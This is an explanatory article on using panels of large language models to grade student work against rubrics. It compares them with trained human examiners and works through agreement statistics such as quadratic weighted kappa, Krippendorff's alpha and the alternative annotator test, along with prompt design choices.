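# Panels of large language models as graders of student work, compared with human experts

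## Rubrics, human graders and panels of models

A panel of large language models is two or more different models, of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that score the same student work against the same rubric. A rubric is a table of the qualities a teacher is looking for, with points attached. A fixed calculation or another model then combines the panel's scores and comments into one assessment. Researchers have tried such panels on lesson plans, essays and programming exercises, mostly at universities, and usually judge the combined assessment by how close it comes to the marks of trained people.

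At the University of Trento in Italy, 142 students on a course that qualifies people to teach in secondary schools worked in 35 groups. Each group had two and a half hours to take a piece of teaching that had gone badly in the past and redesign it for a particular class, filling in a template and explaining what they had changed and why. Agostini, Picasso and Ballardini (2024), in *Large Language Models for the Assessment of Students’ Authentic Tasks*, had three experts in teaching and assessment grade all 35 plans, then gave the same plans to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced those seven, but the task would be the same today.

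### The rubric

The people and the models worked to the same rubric, which had five criteria. A criterion is one quality that the grader scores separately: here the grasp of different forms of instruction, the choice of teaching strategies, the learning objectives, the step-by-step plan of activities, and the group's critical reflection on its own redesign. Each criterion had four performance levels, each with a short description and a value from 1 to 4 points, so a plan could earn between 5 and 20. Two of the five rows, in paraphrase:

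| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning objectives | Vague, unmeasurable or out of line with the teaching methods | Present, but too general or loosely aligned | Well defined and mostly aligned | Specific, measurable and fully aligned |
| Critical reflection | Absent, or with superficial reasons | Some, but it could go further | Good, with clear links to the objectives | Deep, with every choice justified by the objectives |

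The second row is harder to apply than the first. A grader can check whether an objective is measurable, but the table doesn't define when good reflection becomes deep reflection. The scores support this. Of the five criteria, scores from the people and models together varied most on critical reflection, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, and least on the plan of activities, with 0.53.

Analytic scoring gives each criterion its own score, while holistic scoring gives one score to the whole piece. The percentage mark on a British university essay is close to holistic, since the marker consults published criteria but records a single number. Analytic rubrics can be much finer than Trento's. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used German medical students' short answers, which raters had scored on a dozen or more criteria each. Nearly all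 of these were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the student had identified the most likely diagnosis. Analytic scores let students see where they gained or lost points, and let researchers see where two graders disagree. However, a merit that no criterion mentions earns no credit.

### How exam boards and universities use human graders

The largest marking operations are for public exams. In England in 2025, more than 1.3 million students taking GCSEs, AS levels and A levels, the main school exams, produced over 17 million scripts. Exam boards used about 73,000 examiner contracts to get them marked, according to Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator.

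Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes how examiners are trained and checked. Most are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching experience. They train on a mark scheme, the exam equivalent of a rubric, and each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before live marking begins. For on-screen marking, most boards keep testing examiners throughout. Senior examiners agree marks for a set of answers in advance, and the system mixes these "seeds" into each examiner's pile without identifying them. Seeds typically make up about one answer in twenty, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira). An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

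Some boards also have two examiners mark a random selection of longer answers, neither seeing the other's mark. In one version, the student gets the higher of the two marks unless they differ by more than a set tolerance. In the other, the second examiner is always senior, and the senior examiner's mark stands. Designers of a panel of models must likewise choose between a fixed rule and a final authority.

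Universities have fewer markers and looser arrangements. London Metropolitan University's *Marking and Moderation Policy* (2025) defines second marking as an independent assessment by a second person. Under Durham University's *Double marking* guidance, two markers must each judge every script in the run and then agree on a mark. If the second marker looks only at a sample, Durham calls it moderation. Durham does not require the second marker to work blind, although a judgement formed after seeing someone else's mark is weaker evidence than one formed without it. University of Westminster's *Marking, Moderation and External Scrutiny* (2026) reserves double marking for modules of 40 credits or more. In other modules, one person marks the work, a colleague reviews a sample, and module-level and external checks follow. Many student essays therefore get a full reading from only one person.

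### How far trained graders differ

Graders still differ after training, most obviously in severity, a stable tendency to score lower than others do. The opposite tendency is leniency. Eckes studied examiners of a German language test and found that they differed strongly in severity. Each examiner was fairly consistent in overall ratings but much less consistent from one criterion to the next.

*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes how exam boards can "scale" the marks of a consistently harsh examiner, adding marks to bring them into line with the senior examiner's. Scaling stops working if the examiner's behaviour changes during the session. Some examiners become slightly harsher or more lenient as they go, and fatigue adds further inconsistency over a long run of scripts.

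Graders can also show central tendency, scoring too near the middle, so that they mark strong work down and weak work up. *Rater effects* describes the halo effect as a general impression of the performance influencing the score on every criterion, so that conceptually distinct qualities get similar ratings. A fluent lesson plan, for example, might get a 4 for its objectives because it reads well. The halo effect defeats much of the purpose of analytic scoring, because five criteria scored from one impression give no more information than a single holistic score.

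*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) collects some older British figures that give an idea of how closely human markers agree on essays. In psychology degrees, first and second markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units, and lower on optional ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Blind paired marking of university exam answers gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. These figures don't reflect differences in severity. If one marker gives every student ten points less than another marker does, their marks still correlate perfectly, which is one reason researchers use several measures of agreement.

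Using about 16.4 million marking events from England's 2017 exams, Rhead and colleagues estimated the probability that a candidate gets the "definitive" grade, meaning the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks. It ranged from 0.52 for one qualification in English language and literature to 0.96 for one in mathematics, though the probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but the exam boards' systems record only one, and Rhead and colleagues note that counting the others would raise the figures. Even so, these are the results of experienced, trained and monitored examiners, and a model's disagreement with a single human grade should be judged against them.

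### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same grader repeats the grading on another day or a different qualified grader does it. The last few paragraphs have all been about reliability. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Strictly speaking, then, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, such as "this student reflects critically on teaching", for a purpose such as awarding a qualification, and not of the rubric itself.

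Agreement between graders cannot reveal an error they all make in the same direction, as research on handwriting shows. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled experiments in which researchers produced more and less legible versions of the same composition and assigned them at random to raters, who were to judge the quality of the ideas. The legible versions scored one standard deviation higher, although the wording was identical. On an exam where marks typically spread ten points either side of the average, that is a ten-point difference for handwriting. If two graders share this bias to the same degree, their reliability will look excellent, but part of what they agree on will have nothing to do with ideas.

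### From essay-scoring software to language models

Computers were scoring essays long before language models existed. Project Essay Grade, which dates from the 1960s, and its successors used features that a programmer could define and a machine could count. Later systems used neural networks that learned their own features from essays people had already graded. Corsi and colleagues cite research from before the language-model era which found that such systems could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary instead of the qualities under assessment. Language models have much the same problem, but they need less preparation. A teacher can paste in a rubric and an essay and ask for a grade in ordinary language, without a stock of graded essays to train on. Early results were modest. In 2023, a GPT model given no examples reached only 0.39 on a set of English learners'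 essays, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.62 once researchers added hand-built linguistic features.

### What a panel does, in order

In the first stage of the Trento experiment, Agostini and colleagues used a program to send the same prompt to several models at once. They told the models to act as an experienced and impartial university lecturer, keep to the rubric, and justify each mark with specific references to the student's text. They included the rubric and the group's plan, but no examples of human grading.

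Each model then grades the work without seeing the others' answers. At Trento, each model had to give a total score, a table with a score and a comment for each criterion, and a list of suggestions for improvement. One lesson plan therefore produced seven tables and 35 criterion scores. Agostini and Picasso (2026) later returned to the written feedback from this set-up in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, because a comment can be good or bad regardless of the score beside it.

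The next step is to combine the models' assessments. The simplest way is an aggregation rule, which is a fixed calculation. If the seven models score a plan's critical reflection at 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the median and the majority vote are both 3, and the mean is 2.7. Such rules can't combine comments, so the panel also needs a merging model, which reads all the answers and writes one combined assessment. At Trento, GPT-4o was both the merging model and a member of the panel. Some designs instead use an arbitrating model, which issues the final grade under stated rules, or add a deliberation round, in which the panel members read one another's assessments and may revise their own.

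The panel's final assessment is laid out much like a single grader's. The last stage is a human check. At Trento, the three experts' grades served as a benchmark for the research, but in ordinary teaching a person would read all or a selection of the panel's assessments before students received them.

### Why use more than one model

Two arguments support the extra trouble, one of them statistical. If each grader's score is off by a random amount, and these errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of graders, so averaging four graders halves it. Seven models that were each typically off by 0.8 of a point on a criterion would, averaged, be off by about 0.3. This reduction depends on the errors being independent. Corsi and colleagues found that three 2026 models from different companies made largely the same errors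 on undergraduate work. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) found that 18 models agreed closely with their own consensus but only moderately with teachers.

The other argument for a panel is that its models can disagree. A single model's score of 3 for critical reflection looks the same whether the case was obvious or borderline. Asking the same model again helps little. When Corsi and colleagues had each of their models rescore 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of assignments, depending on the model. If a panel's seven scores run from 1 to 4, the teacher knows which plan, and which criterion, to look at personally. Exam boards get the same kind of warning when two blind marks differ by more than the tolerance.

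However, two models can give a project very different grades simply because one is generally harsher. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven current models graded student projects out of 100 under a slightly modified version of the rubric that teaching assistants had used. All seven were harsher than the assistants on average, but by very different amounts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 grading about 6 points lower and GPT-6 Sol 48 points lower. A 40-point gap between those two models is therefore roughly normal and no reason to think a project is hard to grade, while a 5-point gap would be more unusual.

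## Measuring agreement between graders

Two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if the graders never give the same score, so whether they agree depends on the measure. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, uses "consensus" for graders who give the same scores and "consistency" for graders whose scores differ in a predictable way. Stemler argues that a single reliability figure can mislead if the researcher doesn't say which of these it measures.

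An example with three essays shows the difference. A human scores them 1, 2 and 3 on a four-point scale, and a model scores them 2, 3 and 4. In the formulas below, $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human's and the model's scores for essay $i$, and $n$ is the number of essays.

### Gaps between scores

The simplest statistics count the gaps between the two sets of scores or average them.

| Statistic | Question | Formula | Three essays |
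|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do the graders give the same score? | Share of essays with $m_i = h_i$ | 0% |
| Adjacent agreement | How often are they within one point? | Share of essays with $\lvert m_i - h_i \rvert \le 1$ | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | How far apart are they on average? | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert m_i - h_i \rvert$ | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |
| Mean signed difference | Is the model harsher or more lenient overall? | $\frac{1}{n}\sum (m_i - h_i)$ | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = +1 |

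A model that scores half the essays a point too high and the other half a point too low has a mean absolute error of 1 but a mean signed difference of 0. The signed difference measures overall severity or leniency, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a panel has no human scores for comparison, researchers can instead average the gap between each pair of members' scores.

Adjacent agreement is a poor measure on a four-point scale. A score of 3 is within one point of a 2, a 3 and a 4, so a grader who gives everything a 3 without reading it misses only the 1s. Suppose a human scores ten lesson plans and gives one 1, two 2s, four 3s and three 4s. The grader who gives only 3s has an adjacent agreement of 90% but an exact agreement of 40%. A 1 or a 4 is within one point of only two levels, so a grader who uses the ends of the scale is more likely to miss, and the measure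 therefore rewards central tendency. Stemler warns that adjacent agreement below 90% would be surprising on such short scales.

The problem is smaller on a ten-point scale, where a grader who always gives the same score is within one point of at most three of the ten levels, but it remains if most scores are close together. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) found that both humans and models scored graduate students' literature reviews close to their own averages on such a scale. They reported adjacent agreement alongside a chance-corrected measure because bunched scores can distort the chance correction too.

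### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. With $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for the two graders' averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

In the example, the human's scores average 2 and the model's average 3, so both sets of scores are −1, 0 and +1 away from their averages. The top of the fraction is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the bottom is √(2 × 2) = 2, so the correlation is 1.

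Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it shows whether two graders put the essays in the same order, whatever the distances between them. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between an essay's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here every $d_i$ is 0, so this correlation is also 1.

If a model's scores correlate perfectly with a human's but differ by a constant gap, subtracting that gap from every model score easily corrects them. Central tendency is harder to spot. If a human gives three essays 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 and a model gives them 55, 60 and 65, the correlation is 1 and the mean signed difference is 0, yet the weakest student gets 15 marks too many and the strongest 15 too few. Of the three measures, only the mean absolute error, which is 10, reveals these errors.

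### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, measures how much smaller the disagreement between two graders is than chance would produce. Of the 65 studies of essay scoring by language models that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed, 38 supplied a QWK, more than any other statistic. Its formula is

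$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (h-m)^2\,O_{hm}}{\sum (h-m)^2\,E_{hm}}$$

The sums run over every pair of score levels $h$ and $m$. $O_{hm}$ is the number of essays that got $h$ from the human and $m$ from the model. $E_{hm}$ is the number there would be, on average, if someone shuffled the model's scores and dealt them out to the essays at random. Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. Many versions of the formula also divide each squared gap by a constant, but this cancels out. The table shows the squared gap for every possible pairing of the scores in the example:

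| | Model gives 2 | Model gives 3 | Model gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human gives 1** | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| **Human gives 2** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Human gives 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The real pairs of scores lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and their average squared gap is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1. If the scores were paired at random, all nine pairs would be equally likely, and the average squared gap would be 21 / 9 = 2.33. QWK is therefore 1 − 1 / 2.33 = 0.57.

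The model in the example gets a QWK of 0.57, which means that its squared disagreement with the human is 43% as large as it would be if the scores were dealt out at random. According to *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), people often interpret QWK as the probability of agreement beyond chance, but that can't be right, because this model never agrees with the human. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) raises the further objection that the quadratic penalty is fixed and may not match the rubric. QWK penalizes mistaking a 2 for a 3 as much as mistaking a 3 for a 4, even if only one of those steps separates a pass from a fail.

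### More than two graders

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the essays. In one common version,

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{essay}}{\sigma^2_{essay} + \sigma^2_{grader} + \sigma^2_{residual}}$$

The three variances measure differences between essays, differences in severity between graders, and whatever variation is left over. The essays in the example have average scores of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 1. The graders' averages are 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.5. Nothing is left over, because the model always scores exactly one point higher, so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A consistency version of the ICC drops the severity term and gives 1.

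Researchers can calculate either version for a single grader or for the average of several. Averages always look more reliable, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its version is reported. Baumartz and colleagues used the consistency version for the average of all graders. When three or four people rated the coherence of German economics students' answers about relocating a startup, the ICC was 0.84, but the graders all agreed on the score for only 8% of the answers.

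For those same ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37. Alpha compares the disagreement between graders on the same essay with the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With squared gaps as the measure of disagreement, $D_o$ in the three-essay example is 1, as it was for QWK. The six pooled scores (1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4) form 15 pairs, whose squared gaps add up to 33, so $D_e$ is 33 / 15 = 2.2 and alpha is 1 − 1 / 2.2 = 0.55. Baumartz and colleagues preferred alpha to QWK because it works for any number of graders and allows missing scores. Between two and five people had rated each answer in their data, and not always the same ones.

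### Why similar students lower the figures

QWK and alpha both divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance. If the students' work is of similar quality, even scores paired at random will be close together, so the same gaps between graders will produce a lower QWK or alpha than they would in a mixed class. The two invented classes below have four students each and identical gaps between the human's and the model's scores.

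| | Mixed class | Similar class |
|---|---|---|
| Human's scores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Model's scores | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Gaps | 0, +1, 0, −1 | 0, +1, 0, −1 |
| Exact agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.77 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The average squared gap is 0.5 in both classes. In the mixed class, the gap expected by chance is 2, so QWK is 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the similar class, the gap expected by chance is also 0.5, so QWK is 0.

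The zero is correct, because the model's scores in the similar class don't help to tell the better students from the weaker ones. For a student who wants to know whether the mark is roughly right, the useful measure is the mean absolute error, which hasn't changed. Scores varied least on the Trento criterion for the plan of activities, so a low kappa or alpha there would not by itself mean that the graders were far apart.

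In an extreme case from Baumartz and colleagues' medical data, three graders applied two yes-or-no criteria to answers about a spider bite and were unanimous on 96.2% of the answers for each criterion. Alpha was 0.93 for the criterion about a treatment and −0.006 for the one about a possible diagnosis. An alpha of −0.006 would result if, for example, 50 of 52 answers received three noes and the other two each received one yes and two noes. Since almost no answers named the diagnosis, chance alone would make the graders nearly unanimous.

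### Rules of thumb

Li and colleagues use widely adopted labels for QWK, in which values up to 0.20 are poor, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 good, and anything higher very good. Conventions for alpha tend to be stricter. Baumartz and colleagues call alpha good above 0.8 and only tentatively acceptable at 0.68. Stemler gives the usual minimum as 70% for exact agreement and 0.70 for correlations.

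By these standards, the model that was wrong about all three essays has moderate agreement on QWK, perfect agreement on correlation and no agreement on exact scores. The two invented classes would be rated "good" and "poor" despite having identical gaps. Stemler notes that kappas from different studies can't meaningfully be compared unless the scores are spread across the levels in the same proportions, so any universal cut-off is hard to justify. A more informative test is whether the model agrees with qualified people as well as they agree with each other on the same work.

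### Keeping a grader out of its own reference

A comparison between a model and experts is unfair to the model if it measures how far each grader is from the experts' average, because that average includes each expert's own score but not the model's. If three experts grade a plan, for example, each expert's score makes up a third of the average and pulls it towards that score.

The size of this advantage follows from a little algebra. Call the experts' scores $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first expert's distance from the mean of all three is

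$$a - \frac{a+b+c}{3} = \frac{2a-b-c}{3}$$

and the distance from the mean of the other two is

$$a - \frac{b+c}{2} = \frac{2a-b-c}{2}$$

With three experts, a score is 1.5 times as far from the mean of the other two scores as from the mean of all three, because the mean of all three includes the score itself. If the experts give 4, 2 and 2, the 4 is 1.33 points above the mean of all three but 2 points above the mean of the other two. For $k$ graders the factor is $k/(k-1)$, which is 1.17 for a panel of seven, and the difference soon becomes negligible in larger groups.

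With three expert graders, including an expert's own score in the average can reverse a result. If the experts are on average 0.4 points from the mean of all three and the model is 0.5 points from it, the model looks worse than a typical expert. But the experts are on average 0.6 points from the mean of their two colleagues. A fair comparison also measures the model against those same pairs of colleagues, which will probably increase its distance a little because the mean of two experts is less stable than the mean of three. Wang and colleagues plotted individual human assessors and models against the average human score, which favours the humans unless each assessor's own score is left out of the average.

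### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this leave-one-out comparison into a yes-or-no statistical test of whether a model agrees with the remaining human graders at least as well as the left-out human does. The test needs at least three people to grade the same pieces of work, usually 50 to 100 of them. The Trento experiment, with three experts and 35 plans, would have had enough experts but rather few plans.

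The researcher sets one human grader aside, then checks for each essay whether the model's score or that human's score is closer to the remaining humans' scores. Whichever is closer wins the essay, and a tie counts as a win for both. For example, if three humans give 2, 3 and 3 and the model gives 3, the model beats the human who gave 2, because the other two both gave 3, and it ties with each of those two.

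Over all the essays, this produces two proportions. One, $\rho^f$, is how often the model was at least as close as the left-out human, and the other, $\rho^h$, is how often the human was at least as close as the model. The model beats that human if a significance test shows that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for a model being cheaper and quicker than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled graders such as trained students, and 0.1 for untrained online workers. If an expert is at least as close on 80% of essays, the model has to be convincingly above 60%. With 100 essays, 75% would normally be enough, but 65% would not, because a margin that small could be due to chance.

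The researcher repeats this with each human left out in turn and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half the humans, which here means at least two of the three.

A model can pass even if it is worse than the humans, because the allowance can make up for the shortfall. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. The allowance is most generous when the model is compared with experts, because their time costs most, although an exam board might well want to be strictest where the graders are best.

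Lopsided scores cause trouble here too. In one dataset, people rated the consistency of machine-written summaries and gave 89% of them the top score of 5. Mistral, a small model, was the only one whose consistency scores were similarly lopsided, and it passed on consistency even though its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the humans'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the rarer scores in such cases.

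Baumartz and colleagues applied the test to 103 grading criteria with an allowance of 0.15, and at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of them. That is a best case, since they tried about 50 or more combinations on each task, and 42% of all the individual tests were passes. Some of the passes are also weak evidence that a model grades well, because the human graders disagreed among themselves. On whether students had reached a clear conclusion about nudging people to save energy, the human graders' alpha was 0.035, barely above chance, and a model could still pass.

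*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, makes this limit explicit. It no longer requires the same people to grade every piece of work, so it suits large marking operations better. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human scores each, replaces one of the three with the model's score, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the humans' disagreement (1 minus their alpha). For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.6, it may fall to about 0.56.

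In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, this version made more correct decisions than the original test. They also tried it on images with known labels, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But in simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the humans' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

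Both tests take the human graders as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the model shares with them.

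## How one model scores an assignment against a rubric

Each score that a panel combines comes from a call, which is one request to one model and its reply. A model normally keeps no information between calls, so the text of the request, called the prompt, must contain everything the model needs to grade the assignment.

### Inside one grading call

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, printed the prompts they used to score stories by American school students. In the Grade 6 task, students read a babysitter's account of freeing a boy who had got stuck between a washing machine and a dryer. They then retold it from another character's point of view. The fullest prompt has these parts, in this order:

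| Part | Content in the babysitter task |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Score one Grade 6 story by Grade 6 standards, and ignore qualities outside the rubric |
| Task | The babysitter's account and the writing question |
| Rubric | Descriptions of five levels, from 0 to 4 |
| Method | Find evidence, match it to a level, then check whether copying, length or language errors have distorted the match |
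| Graded examples | Five students' stories, one at each level, each with its score and the reasons for it |
| Output format | The evidence, a rationale and a whole-number score, in that order |
| Student text | The story itself, between two markers |

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The evidence and justification it writes can therefore influence the score only if they come before the score. Even then, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, a model's stated reasoning may not match its answer.

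Some prompts also include a reference answer, which suits a calculation with one correct result better than open-ended work. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded notebooks that mixed code, charts and written analysis in a university machine-learning course. In their example, a student chooses one input to remove from a predictive model, and the correct answers to later questions depend on that choice. They used the instructor's solution to generate a rubric, then had a model loosen any criterion that required the instructor's own choices. They left the solution out of the grading prompt because they expected it to push the model towards rewarding only one approach.

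A program then reads the reply. Hajizada and colleagues required a fixed format, retried invalid replies a limited number of times, and sent any that were still invalid to a person.

### Temperature and identical calls

Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a number $z_i$ and converts these numbers into probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the likeliest tokens dominate:

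$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of giving a lesson plan a 3, a 30% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 4. At a temperature of 0.5, these chances become 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, by convention, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives a 3. If the model writes its evidence before the score, randomness also affects the evidence, and a different opening remark can lead to a different score.

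A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. The hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the output when two options are nearly tied. Some newer models don't allow a temperature of 0. The GPT-5 models that Hajizada and colleagues used required a temperature of at least 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a change in temperature only with its reasoning switched off, and that Google advises against changing the temperature of Gemini 3 models.

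Lower temperatures don't reliably make the scores more accurate either. Frohn, of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, had models score 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant, using two or three yes-or-no criteria for each conversation. The reference score for each criterion was the majority vote of three trained people. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased GPT-5.4 Nano's chance-corrected agreement with that reference from 0.56 to 0.75, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.67 to 0.76. It made almost no difference for the full GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

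Temperature usually has little effect on how severely a model grades. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for 11 models grading Brazilian practice exam essays, and no model's average score changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Small models may be more sensitive. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found that a higher temperature raised a small model's scores more than a large one's.

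### All criteria together or one at a time

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation RAND tested four grading methods on 235 argumentative essays by American students in Grades 6 to 12. The study used five models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since superseded. The errors below are average distances from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, and each range covers the five models.

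| Method | How it works | Error on essays |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call with the original rubric | 11.9–13.6% |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 12.5–15.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6–18.0% |
| Prompt optimisation | Software searches for better wording, using artificial graded examples | 13.7–33.3% |

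On these essays the original rubric did about as well as the rewritten one and usually better than the more elaborate methods. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. Their headline result, that a single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects the choice of model rather than the simplicity of the prompt, because the comparison was with weaker models that also used a single rubric. The result also comes from tasks other than student writing.

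The fifth method, called list of items, has the model judge each rubric item separately, yes or no, and adds up the results. Dev and colleagues tried it on 48 biology answers written by a language model, each graded on up to 22 items. It reduced the error of all three smaller models, most clearly Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which fell from 26% to 16%. The error of the two larger models rose slightly, from 12% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and from 13% to 15% for GPT-4o. Most of these differences are within the margin of error for 48 answers, but the pattern would make sense if small models make more mistakes when they judge many items at once.

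Scoring each criterion in a separate call can also reduce the halo effect, which an overall error figure can miss. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the correlation that remained between a model's scores on different criteria after allowing for the quality of the essay. Using a separate call for each of the five criteria reduced the median correlation across six inexpensive models from 0.31 to 0.16, although one model did not improve. When a model scores all the criteria in one reply, a high score for an essay's argument may raise the score it then gives for grammar.

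Scoring each criterion separately requires more calls. The Trento panel's seven models used 245 calls to grade 35 lesson plans, and would have needed 1,225 with a separate call for each of the five criteria. Splitting can also remove useful context if the parts depend on one another. Hajizada and colleagues graded two to four linked questions in each call so that a mistake a student carried consistently through them would count only once.

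### Labels or full descriptions

It seems obvious that a grader should see the full description of each level, but the evidence is mixed. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared two prompts at a temperature of 0. One gave only the scale and, for analytic scoring, the names of the criteria, such as "Cohesion" and "Grammar". The other added the full descriptions. They tried both on three collections of essays with five openly available models: three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS. The model with the best overall results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, had these QWKs with the human scores:

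| Collection | Essays | Scores per essay | Labels only | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Full descriptions helped all five models when the task was to give a single overall score. For the Llama model in the table, they raised exact agreement from 17% to 47% and nearly eliminated its excess severity. On the two collections with several criteria, descriptions lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one.

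Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. They didn't vary the number of criteria to test this, and the collections also differ in their writers and scales. Scoring one criterion per call with its full description might avoid the problem. Dropping the descriptions is riskier for a specialised rubric. Most graders understand "grammar" in much the same way, but "critical reflection" at Trento meant reflection on the group's own redesign.

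The wording of the descriptions can also affect which models grade most harshly. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric for the Brazilian essays, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For American essays and an English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56. A correction for one model's severity may therefore stop working if the rubric is reworded.

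### Graded examples and reasoning

Xiong and colleagues tested six prompts with GPT-OSS-120B on 500 stories from each of Grades 6, 7 and 8. Three were ordinary prompts, and three followed evidence-centred design, an approach from educational testing. Test designers who use it state what they will claim about a student from a score, what evidence would support that claim and what task would produce the evidence. The table gives the QWKs with the human scores in grade order.

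| | Ordinary prompt | Evidence-centred prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.63, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.73, 0.71 |
| Five graded examples | 0.70, 0.69, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.85, 0.89 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.62, 0.67 |

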